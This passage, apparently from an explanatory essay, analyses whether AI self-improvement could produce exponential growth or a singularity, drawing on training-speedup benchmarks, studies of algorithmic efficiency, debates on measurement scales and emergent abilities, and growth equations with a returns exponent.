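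Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Each model starts from the original code rather than building on an earlier model's work, so the rise from 3 to 52 measures how much better the models became at finding improvements. Opus 4's 3-fold speed-up is equivalent to about 12 compounded gains of 10%, and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up to about 41.

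#### Who made the improvements, and what they improved

| Run | Changes | Total gain | Average gain per change | Source of the changes | Did the improved system make the next change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, to March 2026 | 77 | 31 times as fast | 4.6% | Mostly people; four records share credit with AI agents | No |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | 1 | Gemini trains in 1% less time | 1% | Gemini models, with goals and tests set by people | Possibly; later Gemini models benefited |
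| Autoresearch | about 20 | 12% faster | 0.6% | An AI agent | No |
| Anthropic's task, April 2026 | No published count | 52 times as fast | Unknown | Claude Mythos Preview | No |

In the speedrun and in autoresearch, gains accumulated in the code. The small language models that the code produced had no part in the research, and the people and agents who changed the code did not become better researchers as a result. The gains compounded without recursive self-improvement, much like the outside trend described earlier.

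AlphaEvolve comes closest to a closed loop, because it runs on Gemini models and sped up Gemini's training. But the feedback was weak, because a 1% saving in training time lets Google train a successor slightly sooner or more cheaply without making that successor better at designing kernels. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips, so its work could also speed up later models through better hardware.

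Anthropic's task tests a different part of the loop, namely whether more capable models find larger improvements. On this task, they clearly do. If the same were true of building Claude itself, the design gain g would rise with each generation instead of staying constant. But the task has a fixed goal and an automatic test, so it provides little evidence about how well Claude chooses what to work on, where Anthropic reports that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people.

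### Many small changes or a few large ones

Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. Ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is incremental, so AI systems that are good at incremental work could take over much of AI research. That may be right about how researchers spend their time, but it doesn't show that incremental work produced most of the gains.

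Gundlach and colleagues examined where gains in training efficiency came from. They began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A developer in 2023 could therefore match an older system's performance with 1/22,000 of the compute that 2012 methods would have required. About a thousand successive gains of 1% would produce the same improvement, so steady compounding looks like a plausible explanation.

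Their experiments did not support that explanation. They took a small modern Transformer, reversed its design improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. When they added published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, including better data, the total was still below a factor of 100.

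The proposed explanation is that a few changes become more valuable as compute grows. Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM. Both designs perform better with more compute, but the Transformer improves faster, so the gap between them widens. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives even an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage.

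The other large change was a new rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, which added a factor of 3.7. Everything else that they could account for added about 2.6. The product is roughly 3,360, and the two large changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. (The new rule shows that a change can be simple to make and still have a large effect.)

These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than leading models had in 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the key difference between the two designs by 25% in each direction, the two large changes still provided most of the gains. Their total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, a gap that many small changes might help to fill. But even if small changes filled the whole gap, their share of the 22,000-fold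 gain would be under 30% on a logarithmic scale. The study also stops in 2023, before the growth of methods that train models to reason at length.

The measured value of k also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. If developers trained one modern design with more compute every year, without any new ideas, their algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the advantage over the LSTM keeps growing with scale, but would show no improvement compared with a standard Transformer. Measured algorithmic efficiency can therefore grow exponentially at a steady rate when developers are only adding compute to an existing design.

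The case for fast growth from software alone is weaker if compute limits the benefit of better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers conventionally treat AI capability as the quality of the algorithms multiplied by training compute, so a tenfold gain in algorithms always gives a tenfold gain in capability. It then considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Under that assumption, automated research could greatly improve algorithms, but the full benefit would not come until more chips were available.

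Small changes produced most of the speedrun's 31-fold gain, so small gains do compound at a fixed scale. But the speedrun keeps the size of the model fixed, and all its contestants start with a Transformer, so the kind of change that mattered most in the longer history can barely appear. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds no speedrun change that clearly becomes much more valuable with scale, and reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, expects some of the changes not to work on larger models. On the longer view of the speedrun, its gains have compounded at about 1.6-fold a year, well below the 2.5-fold a year that the 22,000-fold estimate implies.

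Systems that search for small gains automatically can also discard useful algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could reduce performance at small scales but improve it at large ones. A system like autoresearch would discard that algorithm, because it tests each change on a small model for a few minutes and keeps only changes that help immediately.

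## What the model measures, and why steady growth can look like a jump

Gains like the speedrun's have obvious units, such as seconds of training time, but intelligence has no agreed unit, and the shape of its growth depends on the scale we choose.

### The same progress on different scales

People disagree about what intelligence is. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart the systems are. If three systems rank in the order P, Q, R, scores of 1, 2 and 3 fit the ranking, and so do 1, 10 and 100.

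Suppose a measure A obeys the constant-rate model, dA/dt = kA, and let B = ln A be another measure of the same systems. Then B(t) = ln A0 + kt, so dB/dt = k. The same systems therefore grow exponentially when measured by A and linearly when measured by B. Chalmers's proportionality thesis also has the weakness of depending on the choice of scale, because "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone picks one.

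Chess ratings are a real example. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, ignoring draws. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent of fixed strength and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
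|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of winning, which grow by 33% a year. The chance of winning hardly changes after the first eight years. Ord therefore objects when papers describe AI progress in chess as only linear.

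Elo ratings also have no true zero, so percentage growth in them is meaningless. A program that goes from 1,000 to 2,000 points has not doubled its skill, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, so its ratings don't give k directly. Even on a scale with a true zero, k depends on the measure chosen. If A grows exponentially at rate k, then A squared grows at 2k and doubles in half the time.

A mathematical singularity, a finite time at which a model's I goes to infinity, remains after a change to logarithms. If A passes every finite number before that time, so does log A, though it climbs far more slowly. Ord shows that a singularity in either measure implies one in the other. Growth that is merely faster than exponential may not remain so after the change. For example, e^(t²) eventually overtakes every exponential, but its logarithm, t², does not.

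Other changes of scale can turn steady growth into a singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a chess program whose intelligence I at time t equals t, on a scale where perfect play scores 1. The program improves steadily and plays perfectly at t = 1. If its intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the score is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because each extra 0.001 makes the program only slightly better.

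Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from how something is measured. His example is the average time between failures. If a machine stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, which isn't paradoxical because it only means the machine's reliability is 100%.

Toby Walsh's sceptical paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) avoids choosing a scale by assuming that intelligence grows exponentially "in an appropriate and reasonable scale". This is a strong assumption, because any measure that keeps rising smoothly can be rescaled so that it rises exponentially. The claim that AI is improving exponentially can be tested only once someone specifies the quantity being measured.

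### What could stand for I

At least six quantities could play the part of I in a growth model.

| Candidate | What a doubling means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The same thinking in half the time | The thinking may be no better |
| Efficiency | The same work from half the computation | As for speed |
| Number of copies | Twice as many systems working at once | Some work can't be divided |
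| Quality of thought | Nothing agreed | No accepted scale |
| Time horizon | Success on tasks that take people twice as long | Covers a narrow range of tasks |
| Capabilities index | Nothing, because the zero is arbitrary | Depends on the choice of tests |

Speed is the easiest to measure, but Hutter, like Chalmers, distinguishes it from intelligence. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran twice as fast, the inhabitants would notice no difference and make no better decisions. If only one inhabitant sped up, they would have more time to think between events and should decide better, though there may be a limit to what extra thought can do with the same information.

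How much speed helps also depends on the problem. In noughts and crosses, more speed doesn't help a player who already knows the perfect strategy. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no practical computer can search far enough to find it, so a faster program can keep getting stronger. But *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats Walsh's example of a dog that will never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thinks. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that the dominant species on Earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons.

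Efficiency lets developers run a system faster, or run more copies of it, on the same chips. Ord doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make a system good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance might level off on problems where it can't.

More copies provide more labour, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. Yudkowsky adds that many discoveries must come one after another. Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to release chips twice as fast, which suggests that its most valuable next discoveries depend on ones it hasn't made yet. He also cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against a team called The World, although he expects machines to combine their efforts better than people do.

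Quality of thought is closest to what Good had in mind. Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The mathematical version of this definition averages a system's expected performance over all possible environments, giving simpler ones more weight, to get a score between 0 and 1. Exponential growth can't last long on such a scale, since a system at 0.01 would reach the maximum in fewer than seven doublings. But Hutter notes that a tiny lead near the top might still decide who wins a competition, so a bounded score doesn't rule out large practical effects. Ord mentions the AI researcher François Chollet's rival view that intelligence is capability per unit of input. On that view, a system that learns a skill from ten examples is more intelligent than one that needs a million, even if both end up equally skilled.

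#### Time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which devised the measure, usually sets the rate at 50%. At that rate, a horizon of one hour means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The system itself may need much more or much less than an hour.

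*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why human working time is a useful measure. AI systems soon learn to pass any single test almost perfectly, and scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Human working time puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. METR's original study combined three sets of tasks, ranging from snippets of office work that take a person a second to research problems that take a day. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of about 50 minutes.

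This measure has a natural unit and a true zero, so a growth rate k makes sense for it. Its weakness is that the tasks were mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success. METR scored the longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Ord warns that a system's time horizon could become infinite without its intelligence being unlimited. An infinite horizon would only mean that the system never fails at the kind of task in the test, however long the task is. The system might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less compute.

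#### Capabilities index

A capabilities index is a single score for an AI model computed from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Anthropic has its own version. Epoch's method gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then finds the values that best fit the published results. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its ability increases, rising fastest where ability matches the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks.

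The index behaves much like an Elo rating. On any one benchmark, gaining a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. A model that gains the same number of points every year therefore grows linearly on the index and exponentially in those odds. This means the index alone can't show which kind of growth is happening, though it can show whether progress in points speeds up or slows down.

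### How a steady gain becomes a jump on one task

Many tasks succeed only if every step does. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes t steps with probability p^t. On a 200-step task, an error rate of 1% per step gives a 13% chance of success. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises the chance to 37%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 82%.

Suppose a system fails at 8% of steps today and its error rate halves every year. The average number of steps between errors then doubles every year, so the constant-rate model holds exactly, with k = 0.69 per year.

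| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on the 200-step task | Length of task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | almost 0% | 8 steps |
| 1 | 96% | 0.03% | 17 steps |
| 2 | 98% | 1.8% | 34 steps |
| 3 | 99% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 4 | 99.5% | 37% | 138 steps |
| 5 | 99.75% | 61% | 277 steps |
| 6 | 99.88% | 78% | 554 steps |
| 7 | 99.94% | 88% | 1,109 steps |

An observer who tests single steps would conclude that progress has almost stopped, because the last year adds only a sixteenth of a percentage point. Someone who needs the 200-step task done would see a useless system become a fairly good one between years 2 and 5. The task length in the last column doubles every year.

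Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this arithmetic to argue that slowing progress on short tests is compatible with exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete. In their formula, the length at which a system succeeds with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). The length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50%, and the length for 99% is about one sixty-ninth. By this formula, a system that completes ten-hour tasks half the time could complete only nine-minute tasks 99% of the time.

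Real models don't have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately easy task, in which they gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked the model to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the main experiment, was nearly perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth its chance of having made no mistakes was below 50%. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until step 69.

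Part of the reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell, even in larger models. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Reasoning also allowed much longer runs within a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 completed only a handful of steps when it answered directly, while R1, a reasoning model built from it, completed more than 100. A new training method can therefore produce a real jump on long tasks, in addition to the apparent one that comes from multiplying probabilities.

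The formula also ignores self-correction, which has the opposite effect. A system that corrects half of its errors does as well as one that makes half as many and corrects none.

A jump in success on one task doesn't show that the improvement rate has changed, since k is constant throughout the table. But the jump could raise k if the 200-step task were a piece of AI research, because machines would go from contributing almost nothing to doing most of it within a few years.

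### The dispute over emergent abilities

A similar question arose when researchers compared language models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, performance stays near random guessing until models reach some scale, then rises well above chance. They listed 137 such abilities. *Emergence* (2025) traces their broader definition of emergence to physics, where a quantitative change in a system can bring a qualitative change in its behaviour.

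*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives three-digit addition as a striking example of a sudden jump. A model with 6 billion adjustable numbers got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Over the same range, the models' average error in predicting text fell smoothly. Some of the suddenness comes from the choice of sizes, since the last step is a thirteenfold increase and the one before it only about twofold.

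Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that such jumps come largely from the scoring. An answer to a sum counts as right only if every digit is right, so the chances of getting each digit right multiply, as they do for the steps in the 200-step task. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets a four-digit answer right 6% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time gets the answer right 66% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the curves for GPT-3 models became much smoother. They also found that small tests can record a low success rate as zero, which makes the later rise look more abrupt than it is.

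*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), like other textbook summaries, still explains sharp jumps in accuracy by contrasting them with smooth improvement in the underlying probabilities. Berti and colleagues think this explanation goes too far. They point out that partial credit can hide a real failure, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

They also describe several later experiments in which jumps remained after the scoring changed. Du and colleagues (2024) found that jumps on two exam-style benchmarks persisted when they scored models by the probability given to the right answer. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, and found that models abruptly began to memorize the biographies as model size increased, even when measured by prediction error, which is a smooth measure.

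Sun and Wang (2025) examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Scores changed gradually as models got larger, and sometimes fell.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained the same small network at least 200 times at each size, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, each run either learned the task or didn't, and the share that learned it rose smoothly with size. A comparison of thousands of models would then show a gradual rise, while a developer who trains one expensive model at each size could see a sudden jump. The networks were small and most of the tasks were artificial, so it isn't clear how well this describes the largest models.

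Scoring therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but probably not all of them. Progress in the growth model can be smooth on average even if what individual systems can do changes abruptly.

### From ape brains to human brains

Human evolution is a well-known case in which a modest change seems to have brought a large gain in ability. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but only humans have traveled to the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms account for most of the difference. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so it would have produced humans much sooner if a larger brain were enough.

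Natural selection is slow and inefficient, and it worked in much the same way throughout this history. Yet there is no sign that each further improvement in our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the last. He concludes that if steady outside pressure produced steady gains, a mind that used its own gains to improve itself should accelerate.

The brain's energy use provides further evidence, since it accounts for about 20% of the body's total, a heavy demand on any animal. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, more efficient algorithms should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky admits that little can be inferred from this about how large the returns were, but it counts against the view that every modest gain in intelligence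 requires exponentially more hardware.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability in question. In Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which quotes him, Christiano says traits nobody is optimising can change rapidly. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and chimpanzees gained little from being able to build on one another's knowledge. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at usefulness, so it should rise more smoothly.

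This reply depends on whether developers would find the simple changes that evolution left untried for so long. A comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the central question, and argues that evolution was short-sighted in a way that people needn't be. That seems generally right, but developers can be short-sighted too. A system like autoresearch, which tests only small models, could miss such a change, and finding it later would look like a jump.

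Accumulated culture offers another explanation for the gap. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and language lets humans pass on what they learn. No single human brain could have invented a Moon rocket from nothing. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself, including its most awkward implication, that the ability to accumulate knowledge may be a threshold a species crosses only once. His comparison of the eleventh century with the twenty-first supports the objection, because he attributes nearly all the difference in technology to a long series of discoveries, each building on earlier ones, and very little to changes in people's brains.

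He answers that culture itself required better brains. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He also suspects that humans are barely over the threshold. People need years to teach a skill, whereas AI systems could copy one exactly. But he concedes that the first small step in sharing knowledge might be worth more than all the later ones.

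Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a stronger version of the analogy. In that version, evolution produced a brain that gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and AI training will do the same. One clear difference is that language models already learn from centuries of accumulated human writing. They start with much of what culture gave humans, so the human jump is weak evidence that AI will make the same jump. Better individual brains might still explain a large part of the gap between apes and humans, but nobody has measured how much.

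## What happens when the improvement rate depends on the level reached

The constant-rate model assumes that a system at level 1,000 improves by the same percentage each year as it did at level 1. But a more capable system might find improvement easier, because it is a better researcher, or harder, because it has already used up the easy improvements. One extra number in the growth rule covers both possibilities:

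dI/dt = k I^r

The number r is the returns exponent. Doubling the level multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^r, which is 1.41 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1 and 4 if r is 2.

### Three kinds of growth

To solve the equation, put everything that involves I on one side, which gives I^(−r) dI = k dt, and add up both sides from the starting point. With I0 and k both equal to 1, and time in years, the solutions are:

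- r = 0.5: I(t) = (1 + t/2)^2
- r = 1: I(t) = e^t
- r = 2: I(t) = 1/(1 − t)

All three curves start at the same level and speed. The table shows how many years each takes to reach a given level.

| Level | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 18 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The first takes ten months at r = 0.5, eight months at r = 1, and six months at r = 2, so the three curves are hard to tell apart at first. The tenth takes almost 19 years at r = 0.5, still eight months at r = 1, and less than nine hours at r = 2.

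If r is below 1, growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling. At r = 0 the level rises in a straight line, and at r = −1 it takes about 50 years to reach 10. If r is above 1, the level becomes infinite at time I0^(1−r)/(k(r − 1)), which is a mathematical singularity. In the r = 2 example, this happens at one year.

Real progress wouldn't follow an exact power of I, but the result doesn't require it to. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that if the speed is always at least k I^r, with r above 1, the same formula gives the latest possible date for the singularity. If the speed never exceeds k I^r, with r at or below 1, there is no singularity.

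The exponent also changes the value of a head start. In the constant-rate model, a project that starts at twice its rival's level stays twice as good. At r = 0.5, its advantage shrinks to 14% after ten years. At r = 2, the advantage grows rapidly, and after 0.49 years the leader is at 100 and the follower at 1.96. The argument that a self-improving system would leave its rivals behind, even if they improve themselves in the same way, therefore holds only if r is above 1.

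### Why economists call r = 1 a knife edge

Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge solution because, as Ord explains, a randomly chosen r is vanishingly unlikely to be exactly 1, and any deviation eventually produces a different kind of growth. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec worked out what happens when r is greater than 1. If r is 1 + 1/n, with I0 and k equal to 1, the singularity comes at time n. It comes at year 1 when r is 2, year 100 when r is 1.01 and year 1,000 when r is 1.001. The singularity comes later as r approaches 1, but it still comes at a finite time for any r above 1.

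Whether r is slightly below, at or above 1 matters much less over a limited period. After ten years, the level is 13,781 if r is 0.99, 22,026 if r is 1 and about 37,600 if r is 1.01. All three curves rise more than ten-thousandfold, and we could not tell them apart with rough measurements of AI capability. The constant-rate model can therefore be a good approximation for years even if r is not exactly 1.

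How suspicious we should be of an r of exactly 1 depends on what produces it. A savings account with fixed interest has r = 1 because of how the bank calculates interest, so the value is not a coincidence. The objection is stronger if growth is exponential because two opposing effects cancel, such as better researchers and harder problems, since there is usually no reason for such effects to cancel exactly.

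Some economists have arrived at r = 1, which gives exponential growth, by elimination. Sandberg quotes a paper that sets two conditions for a plausible history of knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, which excludes r above 1. Going back in time, it must also approach zero without ever reaching it, which excludes r below 1. (The r = 0.5 curve above reaches zero two years before the start.) Sandberg objects that the argument assumes a highly simplified model holds for all of time, even though a model with a singularity might describe a process well for a long period and then fail.

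World population seems to have grown this way. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to population, so r was about 2. In his model, more people produce more inventions, and better technology feeds more people. A forecast of constant exponential growth would therefore have been wrong for most of history. But growth fell below Kremer's curve in the 1970s, long before the point where the curve becomes infinite, so a forecast that followed the curve to its singularity would also have been wrong.

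### Effort against recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, the speed of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. If optimization power grows as I^a and recalcitrance as I^b, the speed of improvement grows as I^(a − b), so r = a − b. The table is for the case where the machine does all the work and its optimization power is proportional to its level, so a = 1.

| Recalcitrance | r | Growth |
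|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 2 | Singularity |
| Constant | 1 | Exponential |
| Rises as the square root of I | 0.5 | With the square of time |
| Rises in proportion to I | 0 | Linear |

Bostrom considered constant and falling recalcitrance. According to Benthall's summary, Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to be lower for machines than for people, because of the physical properties of computers. Unlike falling recalcitrance, a low but constant recalcitrance raises k and leaves r at 1, so growth is faster but still exponential.

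Benthall worked out the last row of the table. He let recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence, as effort does:

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

Here a, b, c and d are positive constants. Once I is large, b and d hardly matter, and the speed approaches a/c. If effort equals I and recalcitrance is 1 + I/100, the system reaches level 10 in 2.4 years, almost as quickly as in the constant-rate model. But it takes 17 years to reach 1,000 instead of 6.9, and 109 years to reach 10,000 instead of 9.2, because it can never gain more than 100 points a year.

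Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because a system would make the easiest improvements first. That is plausible, but recalcitrance need not rise linearly with intelligence. If it rose with the square root of intelligence, growth would speed up over time but stay slower than exponential. His conclusion also depends on effort rising only in proportion to intelligence. Benthall says the argument is not decisive.

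### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis combines effort and recalcitrance in a single claim. Yudkowsky quotes a later version, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence leads to an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If δ is a percentage, a designer that is 10% better than its predecessor can produce a successor that is 10% better than the predecessor could have produced. Every generation then gains the same percentage, which gives r = 1 if each generation takes equally long.

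Chalmers's argument therefore starts from the case r = 1, but he needs the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. A hundred gains of 10% multiply the level by nearly 14,000, so it would be enough for r to stay close to 1 over that range.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that this kind of growth assumption is scientifically implausible. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes Chalmers's support for the thesis as brief and offers some evidence against the thesis. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, but they appear to have gained much less.

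The criticism that Chalmers says little to defend his most important premise seems fair. The transistor evidence is weaker, because there is no agreed scale on which something could be "33 million times more intelligent", and because the comparison measures the return on hardware, while the thesis is about the return on better designers. Each extra transistor could add less intelligence than the last even if each gain in intelligence still brought a proportionate gain in design ability.

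### The return on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky compares the return on reinvested thinking to the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team raised the factor to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If the factor had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have levelled off.

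Suppose each percentage gain in self-improvement makes possible another gain m times as large. If the first gain is 10% and m is 0.9, this is the shrinking series described earlier, and after twenty rounds the level is 2.3 times the original. If m is 1, as in Chalmers's thesis, every gain is 10% and the level is 6.7 times the original. If m is 1.1, the gains are 10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on, and the level is 134 times the original.

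Yudkowsky's historical evidence on returns is mixed.

- Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for a steady rise in rating.
- Better chess software has brought much larger gains. Deep Rybka 3 had about a fifth of the processing speed of Deep Blue, IBM's famous chess computer, but a rating 500 points higher.
- Intel's spending on research has grown exponentially, and the computing power of its chips has grown faster still.
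- The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but it is doubtful that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

He concludes that no single law governs returns on thinking. He considers each case a fact about a different input, and wants a model of the underlying causes that could explain all of them. Building such a model uses the evidence better than choosing the one case that most resembles AI.

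His own expectation of rapid growth rests partly on economic history. People with essentially unchanged brains could reinvest their gains only in better tools and institutions. If that was enough for roughly exponential economic growth, he argues, an AI that could also improve its own thinking should grow faster. But the number of brains increased enormously over the same period, and part of the growth came from adding researchers, so it is less clear how much a fixed group of minds could have achieved.

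### From diminishing returns to an exponent

A small model connects the returns on research to r. Let S be the total research done so far. The system does research at a speed equal to its level, I, so dS/dt = I. Its level depends on S, with I = S^p. If p is 1, every unit of research adds the same amount to I. If p is below 1, each unit adds less than the one before.

Since S = I^(1/p), the growth rule becomes dI/dt = p I^(2 − 1/p), so r = 2 − 1/p. If p is 1, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If p is 2/3, r is 0.5, and if p is 1/2, r is 0 and growth is linear. If returns diminish so sharply that I is the logarithm of S, the level is about 16.6 after a million years. Growth is slower than exponential for every p below 1, so on this model even slightly diminishing returns prevent an explosion.

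The first of two good replies is that a fixed gain per unit of research may be the wrong baseline. Discoveries in computing often bring percentage gains, and if each unit of research multiplies I by the same factor, then I = e^S and dI/dt = I^2. Moravec made this assumption about computer speed. Speed grows exponentially when people do the research at a steady pace, as in the version described earlier, but if computers do it, r is 2 and speed reaches a singularity. He notes that part of that curve could be mistaken for an exponential.

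The second reply is that the model holds the number of machines constant. Suppose instead that the machines spend half their effort on research and half on building more machines, and that total effort is the number of machines multiplied by their quality, which is the square root of S. The number of machines and the stock of research then rise at the same speed, so total effort eventually grows as S^1.5, and r is 4/3. With this reinvestment, the same diminishing returns that gave linear growth for a fixed number of machines give a singularity.

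This happens because machines that build more machines at a steady rate already grow exponentially, so any improvement in their quality makes growth faster than exponential. Sandberg describes a similar economic model, in which innovation and capital produce explosive growth together but not separately. But the machines need chips, energy and raw materials at a steady cost. Chip factories also take years to build, so this loop could have a higher exponent than software research and still be slower for a long time.

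Software efficiency can take the place of extra machines. Ord shows this with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dI/dt = δ L^λ I^(1−β)

In this equation, I is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If a fixed number of people do the research, r is 1 − β, which is below 1. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to I, and r becomes 1 + λ − β.

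For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 0.5 with a fixed human team and 1.3 with AI researchers. So progress that slows under human researchers could accelerate under automated ones, even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate. There is a singularity if λ is greater than β.

### Growth beyond exponential without a singularity

In the rule dI/dt = k I^r, every curve that grows faster than an exponential has a singularity. Ord shows that this is peculiar to powers of I. He replaces k I^r with any positive function f(I) and asks how long the level takes to reach infinity. A small rise dI takes time dI/f(I), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(I) from I0 to infinity. The curve has a singularity exactly when this integral is finite.

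For f(I) = I^2 and I0 = 1, the integral is 1, which matches the date of the singularity in the earlier example. For f(I) = I, the time to reach a level is ln I, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity. The function f(I) = I ln I, with I0 > 1, lies between the two. Its percentage growth rate is ln I, which keeps rising, so I eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(I ln I) is ln(ln I), which also grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so there is still no singularity. The solution is I0^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential.

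Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he adds a logarithmic term to exponential growth, giving dW/dt = W + W ln W, where W is knowledge. The extra term represents a network effect. If a network has n users and its value to each user is proportional to ln n, its total value is proportional to n ln n. He thinks Metcalfe's better-known estimate of n^2 is too high, because the internet does not become twice as valuable to one person when it doubles in size. The choice matters because a growth rate proportional to n^2 leads to a singularity, unlike one proportional to n ln n.

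(Kurzweil gives the solution as e^(e^t), which solves the equation without the first W. Starting from W = 1, the full equation gives e^(e^t − 1), as Moravec found.)

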